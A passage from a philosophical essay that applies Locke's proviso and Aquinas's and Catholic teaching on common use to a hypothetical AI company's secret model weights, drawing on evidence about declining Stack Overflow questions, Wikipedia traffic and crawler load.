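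The rule against spoilage hardly applies to a file, which keeps as well as gold does. But Gordon suggests that it might forbid an inventor who hates humanity from destroying her notes on a cure for cancer. Millbrook's models go out of date quickly, and the rule might also count against deleting an old one that a university would gladly have taken. Millbrook could answer that the old model would reveal how the new one works, so keeping it secret is still useful.

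Locke's principle of charity might require more. Suppose a woman in a flooded district needs to know how to make her well water safe, and the only help she can reach in time is Millbrook's model, which she can't pay for. She has a right to the answer, which costs Millbrook almost nothing to give, but not to the weights, which would be useless to her. A company that had bought every word of its training text would owe her the same answer, just as a grain merchant with a full barn would owe her bread if she were starving, so this duty doesn't depend on where the text came from.

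The serious argument is over the proviso. In Millbrook's favor, its weights did not exist before it made them, so it has not closed off anything people were using, and anyone else may train a model on the same pages. It may even have added to what people have. Locke said that a farmer who gets from ten enclosed acres what a hundred wild ones would yield "may truly be said to give ninety acres to mankind". Millbrook's subscribers get in a minute an answer that used to take them an afternoon, and they can still use the library.

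### The power plant

Furendal attributes the comparison with a power plant on a stream to a sceptic, who also uses it to point out that developers contribute labour. They clean and label text and pay people to correct the model, much as the engineer supplies the dam and turbines.

Furendal replies that AI developers came to the web when it held an abundance of human writing that was cheap to collect, and that those conditions will not return. The programmers' forum Stack Overflow now sells AI developers access to answers that its users wrote for one another. Websites are filling up with model-generated text, and models that train on other models' output may suffer "model collapse", in which errors build up quickly. News sites may lose the income that paid journalists to write well. On this view, everyone will still have the human writing from before about 2022, but people will not keep adding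 to it as they did.

This is a fair reading of the proviso. Locke's standard was whether a latecomer finds land as good as the first settler took, so someone who finds only stony ground can complain even though that ground is untouched. But Furendal relied on the facts as they stood in 2024, and developers have since got a great deal out of generated text, at least where a program can check the answers. Text is also only part of the cost of a model. Suppose Millbrook spent $100 million on a model, $95 million of it on computing and $5 million on collecting text. Three years later, if Epoch AI's sixfold yearly saving in computing held, a newcomer could match that model with 1/216 of the computing, or about $440,000 worth. Even if text had become ten times as expensive, the newcomer would pay about half of what Millbrook paid in total.

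A newcomer who wants to match Millbrook's latest model is much worse placed, because the leading developers have kept advancing. But a missed opportunity to train harms the companies and universities that might have built models. Ordinary readers lose only if the web gets worse for them, and finding out whether it does requires measurement because it can't be deduced from Locke.

### Whether the weights need an owner

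The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects to extending Locke's argument to works of the mind at all. As Chatterjee explains her reasoning, Locke justified taking an apple out of the common because it does nobody any good until one person has the right to eat it. A poem or a method can serve a thousand people at once without belonging to any of them, and it does more good that way. Since nobody needs to own a poem for it to be useful, the poet's labour can't turn it into private property, however hard the poet worked.

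This applies neatly to Millbrook's weights, which are non-rival in the same way, though the chips that run them are not.

Chatterjee accepts for the sake of argument that works of the mind need no owner, but denies that copyright takes anything out of the common. Copyright leaves ideas free and forbids only copying. The American judge Learned Hand said that someone who had never come across Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but somehow composed it independently would be its author. So everyone remains as free to write the poem as before. A patent also binds people who make the same invention independently, so they lose something they would otherwise have had. On this reasoning, Shiffrin's objection succeeds against patents but not copyright.

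Secret weights are like copyrighted works in that a trade secret does not bind a rival who arrives at the same thing independently. If Larkfield trained on the same pages and happened to produce the same weights, Millbrook could not object. Secrecy leaves rivals somewhat freer than copyright does, because trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, as the US Supreme Court said in a passage that Chatterjee quotes. Rivals may therefore study what Millbrook sells and work backwards.

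That freedom is worth less to people who can't afford to use it. Shiffrin compares an author to someone who cuts a new path up a mountain whose summit everybody owns. The pathbreaker may charge something for the work, but she should not be able to block the path indefinitely or set fees so high that they put people off using it. Chatterjee answers that copyright lets anyone else cut an identical path. That answer is good for poems, which cost almost nothing to write, but weaker for models. Furendal cites estimates that Google's first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cost about $900 to train in 2017, and that its Gemini Ultra cost about $190 million in 2023. Larkfield may be able to afford to train its own model, but a village school can't.

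Locke's settlers were in a different position, because a family with an axe and a plough could do what its neighbours had done. Millbrook might reply that it isn't responsible for the price of chips, which is true, and that the school can use an open-weight model that is only several months behind the best. The second reply seems better to me, but it holds only while other developers keep releasing their weights.

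Secrecy also gives less back than a patent, because a patent holder has to disclose the invention. Chatterjee argues that published inventions and works enlarge the common by influencing later creators. After Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, any film-maker could draw on its way of showing people in space. Others can't learn in this way from weights that Millbrook keeps secret. Keeping them secret breaks none of Locke's conditions, which require Millbrook to leave enough for others but not to add to the common. Still, Millbrook can't claim the credit it would get for publishing an invention.

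Millbrook has to be consistent. If its terms of service forbid customers to train a rival model on its answers, customers who agreed to those terms are bound by them. But if Millbrook pursues someone who merely found the answers on a public forum and trained a rival model on them, it is objecting to what it did itself when it copied the forum.

Shiffrin also replies that even if a new work was never part of the common, it should join the common as soon as it exists, as a sign of people's equal standing, unless its nature requires exclusive use. She imagines someone who cuts off a length of hair and leaves it on a beach for people to see. The owner had every reason to control who touched the hair while it was attached, but it is hard to see why that control should continue on the beach. Chatterjee thinks that equal treatment includes respecting an author's special relation to her own work,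 but agrees that some of her rights weaken once the work has spread widely. Millbrook's answers have spread widely, but its weights have not. Comparing the weights to attached hair overstates Millbrook's claim to secrecy, because a company has no body or private life to protect. Still, Shiffrin's argument is about whether Millbrook may stop people from using a copy they already have. Showing that Millbrook must hand one over would take a separate argument.

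### The enzyme in the water

Gordon reads the proviso to mean that a person shut out of a new thing may complain only if he is worse off in his use of the common than if the thing had never existed. Every inventor seems to satisfy this condition. Lambrecht (2015), in *On water drinkers and magical springs*, quotes the economist J. B. Clark, who said that an inventor with a monopoly hurts nobody and likened him to someone who had "caused springs of water to flow in the desert".

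Gordon denies that this always holds. In Gordon's example, an inventor uses freely available substances to make an enzyme that greatly improves people's health, and the authorities add it to the drinking water. Some people who drink it then lose the ability to digest carbohydrates without it. Bread and the enzyme's ingredients are as plentiful as before, but if the law lets the inventor forbid others to make the enzyme, the people who depend on it will starve. They will be worse off than if she had never invented anything. Gordon calls this essentially an argument from reliance: having changed people's position, the inventor can't refuse them what they need to survive in the new one. A milder case is a mathematician who may use only Roman numerals after everyone else has moved to Arabic ones.

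A model could do something similar. Suppose a town's water company has Millbrook's model write and maintain its control software for six years. The program grows until no engineer can follow it, the people who understood the old system retire, and then Millbrook stops serving the town. The library still has its books on hydraulics, but they aren't enough to let anyone run the pumps. The town agreed to the arrangement, but Gordon doesn't think consent settles such cases, because people can't know beforehand how a new thing will change them.

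Someone who never used the model might have an even stronger complaint. Suppose a mechanic relied on a free repair forum that closed because most of its members now ask Millbrook their questions instead. She is like a person who drank the enzyme because it was in the tap water.

Most people don't depend on AI in this way. An office worker who is out of practice at writing letters can practise again, and if another company's model writes them just as well, losing Millbrook's sets her back only an afternoon. The comparison with the enzyme holds only when the old way of managing is gone and nothing equally good has replaced it. Gordon limits the proviso to damage to people's use of the common. A translator who loses clients to a model therefore has no complaint under it, however serious her loss, because she can still use every text and dictionary she used before.

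The example also makes it hard to base a duty on the origin of the training text. The addicts would starve even if the inventor had bought every ingredient from a willing seller, and the town's pumps would stop even if Millbrook had written all its own training text. The duty comes from the product's effect on people's use of the common, so it would remain even if the text came from somewhere else.

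### Nozick's weaker condition

The American philosopher Robert Nozick read the proviso less strictly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If it forbids any taking that leaves others less to use, then nobody may take anything in a world of limited land. Nozick thought its purpose was to keep other people from ending up worse off. Lambrecht explains that this means looking at their overall situation, including any benefits they get from the taker's use of the thing. Someone who would otherwise violate the proviso may still take if he compensates the others.

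This version would suit Millbrook, which can point to free accounts, cheaper software and faster research. Most people are probably better off with its model than without it. Gordon objects to judging the proviso by total benefits, because if the general benefits of a market economy are enough to satisfy it, it will never forbid anything. In Gordon's view, the proviso should protect each person separately, and extra income can't make up for losing some things, such as the freedom to comment on one's own culture. On that reading, Millbrook could not answer the mechanic by pointing to its satisfied subscribers.

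Nozick held that a patent does not deprive others of an invention that would not exist without the inventor. He made an exception for people who invent the same thing independently, and suggested that patents should last about as long as independent discovery would have taken. For AI models, that would be a short time, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best ones. Developers who keep their weights secret lose their advantage when rivals catch up, without the legal time limit that patents need.

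Lambrecht points out that Nozick asks what would have happened without the inventor, when he should ask what would have happened without the exclusive right. Some people would make the thing only if they could control it, but others would make it anyway and take control because the law offers it. In the second case, the public loses something. Some developers publish their weights, so at least some models are made without secrecy. Nobody can say whether Millbrook's would have been, so Lambrecht sensibly suggests judging the whole system of rules rather than each creator's motives.

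Lambrecht's proposed baseline is a world without copyright or patents, where everyone is free to use any published work they come across. By this standard, copyright always breaks Locke's original proviso, since it takes away a freedom that people would otherwise have. Nearly everything Millbrook did is acceptable by the same standard, because everyone would be free to copy published pages. The freedom to use published works doesn't include access to unpublished ones, so it gives no one a right to Millbrook's weights.

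### Three baselines

The verdict on the weights therefore depends on the baseline. The table applies both versions of the proviso to people whom Millbrook shuts out.

| Baseline | Are they worse off? | Enough and as good left in the common | Nozick's weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model exists | Usually not, since books and web pages remain | Met | Met |
| The model exists and Millbrook withholds it after people depend on it; compare their lives before it arrived | Yes, if the old way of managing has gone | Broken for those people | Broken, unless other benefits or compensation cover the loss |
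| The model exists and is open | Yes, always | Broken for everyone shut out | Broken for nearly everyone shut out |

Critics of AI companies often have the last baseline in mind when they say that secrecy deprives the public. That baseline is too generous to the public, because by the same measure a family that won't share its soup recipe makes everyone else worse off. Lambrecht criticises defenders of copyright for choosing a baseline that already gives authors part of the entitlement the defenders are trying to prove. Comparing Millbrook's secrecy with an open model makes the same mistake in the public's favour, because it assumes that people were entitled to the weights from the start.

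The first baseline is too generous to Millbrook if one ignores what has happened since the model arrived. If the model had never existed, the repair forum and the engineers who understood the pumps would still be there. The comparison has to be with that world, not with today's world with the model removed. That is why the middle row can go against Millbrook even though it uses the same starting point as the first.

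### What a breach would require

Suppose Millbrook does break the proviso. Gordon distinguishes a *liberty* to use something, which means that one does nothing wrong by using it, from a *claim*, which means that someone else has a duty. Everyone has a liberty to use the common, and Gordon finds in Locke no duty "to account to our co-owners for any profit", except in cases of charity or waste. Someone who draws water may sell it and keep the money, as long as he doesn't leave the river unfit for others. If he does, he loses the right to keep others away from what he made, but he doesn't owe them a share of his earnings.

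This remedy works well for a patent. The inventor has already published the method, so once the law stops enforcing the patent, the addicts can make the enzyme themselves. The remedy achieves much less for secret weights, because a liberty to use a file doesn't help someone who can't get the file. Courts could refuse to help Millbrook against people who had copied its model by studying its answers, or strike out terms that forbid such copying. Making the company hand over the file would need a stronger basis, and Gordon says that the proviso by itself gives people no right to society's active help. Her argument from reliance does suggest a duty to the town, but that duty would most naturally be to keep the service running until the town can manage without it, since publishing the weights would not teach anyone how the pumps work.

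Gordon also describes a compromise in which a creator may charge for her work but not refuse it. Suppose that someone invented the symphony and that this made every composer $100 richer. Nobody should be able to own a musical form, but the inventor could fairly charge each composer up to $100, because none would be worse off than before. Under such a rule, Millbrook would have to serve the people who depend on it and could charge them no more than the money its model brings them, but it would not have to pay them.

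Nozick's version allows payment to the people who lose, and the baseline fixes the amount. Suppose the town spent $2 million a year running the pumps before the model and $1.2 million with it, and has to spend $3 million after Millbrook withdraws. Compared with a world without the model, the town loses $1 million a year, so Millbrook owes that amount. Compared with an open model that the town could have kept using, it loses $1.8 million a year. Millbrook might also ask for credit for the $4.8 million the town saved over six years, at $800,000 a year, since Nozick counts benefits as well as losses. These figures wouldn't change if Millbrook's profits doubled, and a town that never used the model and can still run its pumps would get nothing.

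## Check whether other people are left worse off

Programmers have watched something similar to the hypothetical closure of the mechanic's repair forum. Whether they have a complaint under Locke's proviso depends on whether public knowledge has shrunk or become harder to use, and whether people now have something as good in its place.

Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, listed seven risks from models like it. They thought four of these bore directly on the commons: models might fill the web with poor text, weaken democratic debate, make writing more uniform, and give people less reason to contribute. They noted that hardly anyone had studied these risks at the time. The best evidence now concerns the last of the four.

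### Questions that nobody posts

On Stack Overflow, questions and their answers stay public for the next programmer with the same problem. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises early research that found activity on the site fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, though that figure is now out of date.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, tracked 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages, from two years before ChatGPT to three years after. By November 2025, people were posting about 80% fewer questions than projected from the trend in the two years before ChatGPT. The number of questions fell for every language, and tended to fall fastest for those with the most questions before ChatGPT.

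The 80% figure is only as reliable as the three-year extrapolation behind it, and it includes the effect of anything else that drove programmers away in that time. But Han and colleagues cite research showing no comparable fall on Reddit, where people mostly come to talk, so people have not simply given up on forums.

Most of the missing questions are easier ones. The researchers had a language model sort 54,600 questions about Python, the most popular language on the site, by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about 33% were basic and 13% advanced. Three years later, about 7% were basic and 54% advanced, but the total was much smaller. If Python questions also fell by 80%, then only 20 arrived for every 100 expected from the old trend, and about 11 of those were advanced and one was basic. At the earlier shares, the 100 would have included about 13 advanced questions and 33 basic ones. The sorting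 is approximate, because the researchers labelled 324 questions but checked the model only against the 124 on which all four human annotators agreed.

The loss of basic questions arguably matters little, because many people had already asked how to reverse a list in Python and the answers are still available. People also continue to ask publicly about new things. For example, the share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface grew nearly nineteenfold. Han and colleagues worry more about beginners, who used to learn by asking and answering the easy questions.

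In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) grouped 926,739 users by what each had done in the year before ChatGPT's release, to see whose habits changed. People who had mainly asked questions asked fewer afterwards and answered more. Their answers became more like the ones OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote for the same questions, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. People who had mainly answered questions answered fewer. The data stop in November 2023, and about 95% of the users had posted too little for the researchers to assign them a role. Kim and colleagues also point out that a private exchange with a chatbot leaves no archive for others to search.

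So the archive is intact, but people are adding much less to it. Someone with a fault in software released in 2026 is a latecomer in Locke's sense, and she will probably find fewer public answers than if people had kept contributing as they used to.

### Wikipedia's readers and its crawlers

Wikipedia's losses are smaller, and their cause is less clear. People viewed its pages 8% less in 2025 than in 2024, and 11.7% less in the first five months of 2026, according to *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), which Wikimedia's Swiss chapter commissioned. Human page views in May 2026 were the lowest since the counts began in 2015.

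Wikipedia's page views began to decline before chatbots. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, reports that annual page views fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. New registrations fell from 317,000 a month to 202,000, so fewer newcomers are joining the people who maintain the encyclopedia. Henner mainly blames a change in how younger people look for information, and thinks AI sped up the decline. Over the same years the number of edits rose by 37%, and the encyclopedia gained articles and improved in quality.

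*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of Google's AI Overviews, generated answers that sit above the search results. Google began showing them to American users by default in May 2024, but did not start in the European Union until early 2025. The researchers compared monthly visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, and made a similar comparison with French. English visits fell by about 5% relative to both, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect fell on American readers, their visits from search dropped by 12% to 14%.

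The data end in December 2024 and cover visits, not edits or donations. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure of search visits. Even if the estimate is right, a reader who got the date of a battle from Google's summary has lost nothing. The harm would come later, if fewer visitors meant fewer editors and less money. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 5 billion people use Wikipedia's content somewhere, compared with 1.5 billion who read it on the site each month. For the larger number, the Foundation assumes that nine in ten internet users see the content through search engines.

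Crawlers cause more direct harm, because using a server, unlike reading an article, leaves less capacity for others. Bots made more than 88 billion page views in 2025 by the Pew Research Center's count, about a third of the total, but they cause a larger share of the cost. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain that human readers tend to want the same popular pages, so data centres near them keep copies. Bots also read pages that nobody has opened for months, and those requests have to travel to a central data centre. Bots therefore account for at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. The bandwidth used to download images and video had also grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting pictures for AI models.

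When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people streamed a video of a 1980 debate at once. Some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues at the Wikimedia Foundation say its systems should have coped, but that bots had used up the spare capacity. An hour of slow pages is a small harm to readers, and the engineers' time and server bills are a larger one. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) object in *Mining the commons* that Wikipedia's donors are unwittingly subsidising companies' training.

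Some companies now pay Wikimedia's commercial subsidiary for faster bulk access. The subsidiary earned $8.3 million in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), or about 4% of the foundation's $208.6 million budget. In spring 2026 the foundation also began limiting the scrapers, but it can stop only about 30% of abusive requests. Smaller projects have the same problem but no such subsidiary. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes crawlers overwhelming the sites of free software projects. Huang and Siddarth counted servers and cables as part of the commons but did not include crawler load among their seven risks.

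### Sites that close

Website owners have begun to keep crawlers out with paywalls, robots.txt files and commercial blocking services, and Tarkowski and Valdelli report that Wikipedia's editors then have trouble reaching the sources they cite. News publishers have a clear motive to block crawlers, since both their direct visits and their visits from search fell after Google introduced AI Overviews and changed its ranking system in 2024, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025).

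Wikimedia's download limits give some idea of who loses from such restrictions. In April 2025 the foundation asked anyone collecting media files to make no more than two requests at a time and to stay under 25 megabits a second. Its media collection then held 144 million files. Copying them all at that speed would take about a year and a half if they averaged one megabyte, and more than seven years if they averaged five. The foundation publishes bulk copies of Wikipedia's text, but an editor using the name HaeB complained in a comment on Mueller and colleagues' article that it had offered no bulk copies of the media files for over a decade.

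HaeB worried more about the right to copy a whole project and start again elsewhere. Spanish-speaking editors used that right in 2002, partly because they feared advertising. Mueller replied that the foundation would allow exceptions to its limits and would send some users to the paid service. Millbrook can easily ask for an exception or pay, but a graduate student or a group of unhappy volunteers will find that harder.

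Robots.txt has a similar effect, because a university's crawler will probably obey it and many AI developers don't. Where an owner blocks everyone and then sells access, as Stack Overflow does, the largest developers can still get in. These restrictions have made common knowledge harder to use for people who had no part in the dispute. The argument so far rests only on the access rules, and someone would have to count how many researchers they have stopped.

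### Generated text

Huang and Siddarth expected models to add text of uncertain quality to the web faster than people could. One bad example is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its model. It copies liberally from Wikipedia and adds its own errors, which readers can't trace because it has no public edit history. But examples like this can't show whether the average page has got worse. Bot Populi argues that model-written text will make human expression steadily more uniform, but offers no measurements.

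Generated text might also make the stock of available text less useful for training, through the "model collapse" that worried Furendal. Huang and Siddarth also cited an estimate that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. Leading models have still kept improving through 2026, largely through the better methods that Kaplan describes, some of which deliberately use generated text. Their developers can also filter the text they collect, buy more, and keep archives from before 2022. A newcomer who depends on a recent copy of the web may do worse. So far, uniformity and the exhaustion of good text remain predictions, while contributions have already fallen on at least one important site.

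### Whether a model is "as good"

Programmers left Stack Overflow because they found something quicker. The main chatbots have free versions, and Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year.

People can also download a model and run it themselves. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones, based on test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The gap used to be wider. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put it at nearly ten months in December 2024, counting from the first closed model that scored as well as each open one.

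The measured lag depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind in ordinary use than the headline figures suggest. The gap could also widen again if closed developers gain an advantage by training directly on their users' feedback, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts.

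Someone who has to use a model three months behind Millbrook's newest has no grounds to complain that it isn't "as good", because the newest model was never part of the common. The lag matters only where a model has to replace something people have lost, and there it makes very little difference. The chatbot that first drew programmers away from Stack Overflow ran on GPT-3.5, which today's open-weight models far outperform. If GPT-3.5 was good enough to draw programmers away, a model three months behind the best is a good substitute for the answers the forum gave each person who asked.

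Millbrook's free version is a worse substitute for what the forum gave everyone else. One public answer on the forum could serve thousands of later readers, and other programmers could correct it. Millbrook can also end free access whenever it likes. Nobody can take back downloaded weights, but running the larger models requires expensive machines.

AI models are also a worse substitute in some languages than in others. Bot Populi cites a survey that classes over 90% of the world's languages as having too little digital text to train models well. Swahili has about 100 million speakers, but its Wikipedia has only 80,000 articles by Henner's count. If its volunteers stop contributing, its readers lose a larger part of what they had and may get a weaker model in return. On Gordon's reading, which protects each person separately, an English-speaking programmer's gain cannot make up for that loss.

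Most English speakers with ordinary questions are probably better off than they were in 2022, regardless of what has happened to the forums. The proviso most strongly supports claims by people whose language or subject the models handle badly and whose public sources are also shrinking.

### Lost use and lost income

Some of the harm that critics describe is lost income. Bot Populi reports that video game character artists have lost commissions to image generators, and news sites that lose visitors lose advertising. Like the translator's lost clients, these losses fall outside the narrow form of the proviso. Nozick's wider reading counts them, but it also counts everything the artist gains from AI, so many people who lose a little work will count as better off overall.

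Lost income can still lead to lost use. If a local newspaper loses a third of its advertising but survives, its owner is poorer but its readers have lost nothing. If it closes and takes forty years of reports offline, people lose part of the common stock of knowledge, such as why the town moved its bridge. A fall in publishers' revenue is therefore a warning about the commons, but counting it as damage to the commons as well as to publishers would count the same loss twice. Courts in copyright cases consider something different, the effect on sales of a particular work.

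### Training or the product

Much of this harm comes from people using the finished model. It would have happened even if Millbrook had bought every page it trained on, so it can't support a duty based on where the text came from.

| Change | Main cause | If Millbrook had bought every page |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions on Stack Overflow | People ask chatbots instead | Same |
| Fewer visits to Wikipedia from search | Generated answers above the results | Same |
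| Load on Wikimedia's servers | Crawlers collecting training data, and crawlers fetching pages for live answers | Less, but live answers would still add to it |
| Sites shutting out crawlers | Owners object to unpaid training and to losing visitors | Some would still close |
| Generated text on the web | People publish what models write | Same |

A defender of the duty can reply that the two are hard to separate, because a chatbot can replace a forum only if it has learned the knowledge shared there. Han and colleagues' results give this some support, since the number of questions fell most where the site already had the most material for a model to learn from. But they measured that material by counting old questions, and popular programming languages also have more manuals and published code, which a model could have learned from instead.

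OpenAI's 2024 agreement to use Stack Overflow's content was a rough test of the reply. People went on posting fewer questions. Such an agreement may satisfy the site's owner, but it gives programmers no reason to come back. Training on the forum's text may well have helped to empty the forum, and Millbrook would have emptied it just as surely with the owner's consent.

The load that crawlers put on websites is the clearest exception. It comes largely from collecting training data, and it uses server capacity that other people then can't use. A careful developer could avoid most of it by downloading bulk copies where they exist and paying for the rest. Developers are obliged to do this, though it would cost little compared with training a model.

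### What would settle it

Counts of questions and page views don't show whether anyone is worse off. A better test would time how long people without a chatbot take to find correct public answers to problems that first arose after 2022, such as faults in newly released software, and compare that with the time for similar problems from before 2022. If the newer problems take longer, the researchers would time people again with a free chatbot or an open-weight model, in both Swahili and English. Anyone who still does worse has a complaint under the proviso.

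Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's comparison between languages would work for edits, registrations and donations as well as visits. For server load, Wikimedia would need to separate the cost of crawlers that collect training data from the cost of those that fetch pages to answer people's questions. To find out who is shut out, researchers could ask a sample of sites for permission to copy them and record which ones refuse a university but license a large developer. A laboratory could train two small models in the same way, one on web pages from before 2022 and the other on an equal amount from after, to test whether generated text has made the web worse as training data.

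All of this would measure the combined effect of every developer. Programmers who left Stack Overflow had several chatbots to choose from, and without Millbrook's they would have used Larkfield's. To isolate Millbrook's effect, researchers would have to count how many people go back to asking questions in public when its model alone is unavailable for some time, such as during a long outage or a ban in one country.

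## Apply Aquinas and Catholic teaching on common use

Locke's proviso depends on whether other people end up worse off, so applying it takes a lot of measurement. Aquinas was more concerned with how an owner uses what he owns. On his view, Millbrook could show that it had harmed nobody and still owe something, if it keeps to itself what others need.

### Private management, common use

Aquinas discusses property in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), in a question on theft and robbery. In its second article he distinguishes two powers an owner has. One is the power "to procure and dispense" things, meaning to acquire, manage and distribute them. He argues that people may hold this power privately because they take more care of what is theirs and leave shared work to others, because affairs run in better order when each person has charge of particular things, and because people quarrel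 less when they have divided their possessions.

The other power is use. Under the principle of *common use*, an owner must treat his goods "not as his own, but as common", which means being ready to share them with people in need. Aquinas thought people divided property by agreement, as a reasonable addition to natural law, which didn't itself assign particular things to particular people.

Some of Aquinas's reasons for private management apply better than others to Millbrook's weights. The argument from care is strong, since few investors would pay for the chips and engineers if anyone could take the result. The argument from order has some force too, because somebody has to fix the model's faults and answer for them. The argument from peace is weak, because two companies can each have a copy of the same file and would have only the chips to run it on to quarrel over.

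Basil, a fourth-century bishop, compared the rich to people who arrive early at the theatre and keep everyone else out. Aquinas replies that arriving early is not wrong if it prepares the way for others. Likewise, a rich man may be the first to take something common as long as he gives others a share, but he sins if he excludes them "indiscriminately". Millbrook arrived early at the web, and latecomers can still get in. With the weights, it gives a share to anyone who can pay. That is a real share, but setting the price without regard to need might still count as indiscriminate exclusion.

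### Surplus, need and who decides

In article 7 Aquinas says that whatever some people have "in superabundance" is due, by natural law, to the poor. He treats this as a debt, and he has already said in article 3 that keeping back what one owes is the same kind of injury as taking unjustly. Where he discusses almsgiving elsewhere in the *Summa*, he explains surplus as what remains after an owner has provided for himself and his dependants and kept up his position in life.

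Suppose Millbrook takes in $10 billion a year, spends $6 billion running its service and $3 billion on its next model, and pays $1 billion to shareholders. Its surplus is at most $1 billion if the next model is a necessity of the business, but could be $4 billion if the model is a luxury. A developer can always think of a larger model to build, so a generous allowance for its position would mean it never had a surplus. A fairer allowance would cover what it needs to stay in business against its rivals, although in a fast-moving industry that may be most of the $3 billion.

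Millbrook also has computing power and model weights. Chips that stand idle at night are plainly surplus, because lending them costs little more than the electricity. The weights are harder to classify. They look like surplus because Millbrook could give away a copy and still have its own, but its income depends on being the only seller, and publishing them would end that. Among the weights, the clearest surplus is a model that Millbrook no longer sells, unless releasing it would give away valuable methods or spread dangerous capabilities.

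Ordinary need gives the poor a claim on surplus, but it doesn't entitle any particular poor person to take it. Aquinas allows taking only in urgent need, when someone is in imminent danger and has no other remedy. That person may take another's property, openly or secretly, and this is not theft because need has made the thing his. Someone may also take property to help a neighbour in such need.

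Suppose a nurse in a remote clinic is treating a farmer for a snakebite and doesn't know which antivenom to use. The phone line to the hospital is down, and the clinic's subscription to Millbrook's model has lapsed. If she borrows a colleague's password and asks the model, Aquinas would not call her a thief. As with Locke's duty of charity, her need entitles her to the answer but not to the model's weights.

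Aquinas lets owners decide whom to help in ordinary cases because many people are in need and the same thing can't help them all, so he makes each owner the steward of his own goods. That reasoning applies to bread but not to a file, which can help any number of people at once. Millbrook therefore has less justification than a baker for choosing whom to help, at least until the recipients need its chips to run the file.

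In article 8, Aquinas says that rulers do not commit robbery when they exact, even by force, what their subjects owe for the common good. He doesn't say in this question that rulers should collect surplus for the poor. In *Property and Moral Responsibilities*, Silecchia (2023) presents the duties in modern Catholic teaching as adding to owners' legal rights, not replacing them. So Millbrook could owe its surplus morally without anyone being able to sue for it.

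### From land to know-how

Modern popes have changed how they talk about property. In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), his encyclical on workers and capital, Leo XIII defended private ownership against socialism and called it "sacred and inviolable". In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on AI, Leo XIV calls the right to private property "always subordinate to the universal destination of goods", the teaching that the world's goods are meant for everyone. He also quotes Pope Francis, who denied that Christian tradition had ever treated the right as absolute or inviolable.

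The Global Justice Movement (2026) tries to reconcile the two popes by assigning the older phrase to natural law and the newer one to the common good, which it regards as a human construct. Aquinas's distinction reconciles them more simply, since an owner's power to manage a thing can be secure while its use stays open to people in need. The emphasis has still changed, and *Property in Rerum Novarum* describes more than a century of "backtracking and equivocation" over Leo XIII's strong language.

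The teaching also came to cover more than land. In *Centesimus Annus*, John Paul II (1991) described know-how, technology and skill as a form of ownership no less important than land. He accepted that people normally sell what they make at a freely negotiated price. In paragraph 40 he gave the state the task of defending collective goods, such as the natural environment, that markets alone don't protect.

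He went further in a message to debt-relief campaigners (Vatican, 1999). He said that all private property carries a "social mortgage", a standing obligation to society, and that this now applied to intellectual property and knowledge. Profit alone, he said, could not govern whatever is essential to fighting hunger, disease and poverty. He and the Vatican's observer at the World Trade Organization took the same position on drug patents in the early 2000s, according to the University of St. Thomas' *Intellectual Property and Religious Thought*.

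*Catholic Thought and Intellectual Property* compares bread with patented medicine. If nobody gives a hungry man bread, he may still bake his own, but a patent can stop a sick woman from producing the medicine she needs. Millbrook's secrecy leaves others free to train a similar model, but a clinic can't afford to, so that freedom is worth much less to it than the freedom to bake is to the hungry man.

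### What Leo XIV claims about data and models

In paragraph 65, Leo XIV says that God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family, that everyone has a right to use them, and that this principle, the universal destination of goods, now covers "immaterial and cultural goods". Paragraph 67 adds patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. He objects when these remain concentrated in a few hands "without adequate forms of sharing and access", which suggests that a few companies could hold them if they shared enough. The Acton Institute, a free-market American think tank, notes that he also raises the principle to the same rank as the four that official summaries treat as fundamental, including human dignity and the common good.

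Extending the principle to things that people make has a precedent in Aquinas. When he explains what the rich owe, he quotes Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop of Milan, on the hungry man's bread, the naked man's cloak and buried money, all of which people made. The new step is applying the principle to goods that don't run out when people share them.

Paragraph 108 comes closest to an argument from origin. Leo XIV says that ownership of data can't be left "solely" in private hands, which leaves room for some private ownership, and that governments and communities should help oversee AI. He calls data "the product of many contributors" and says nobody should sell it off or entrust it to a select few. He asks people to think creatively about managing it as a common or shared good, and cites John Paul II's paragraph on collective goods.

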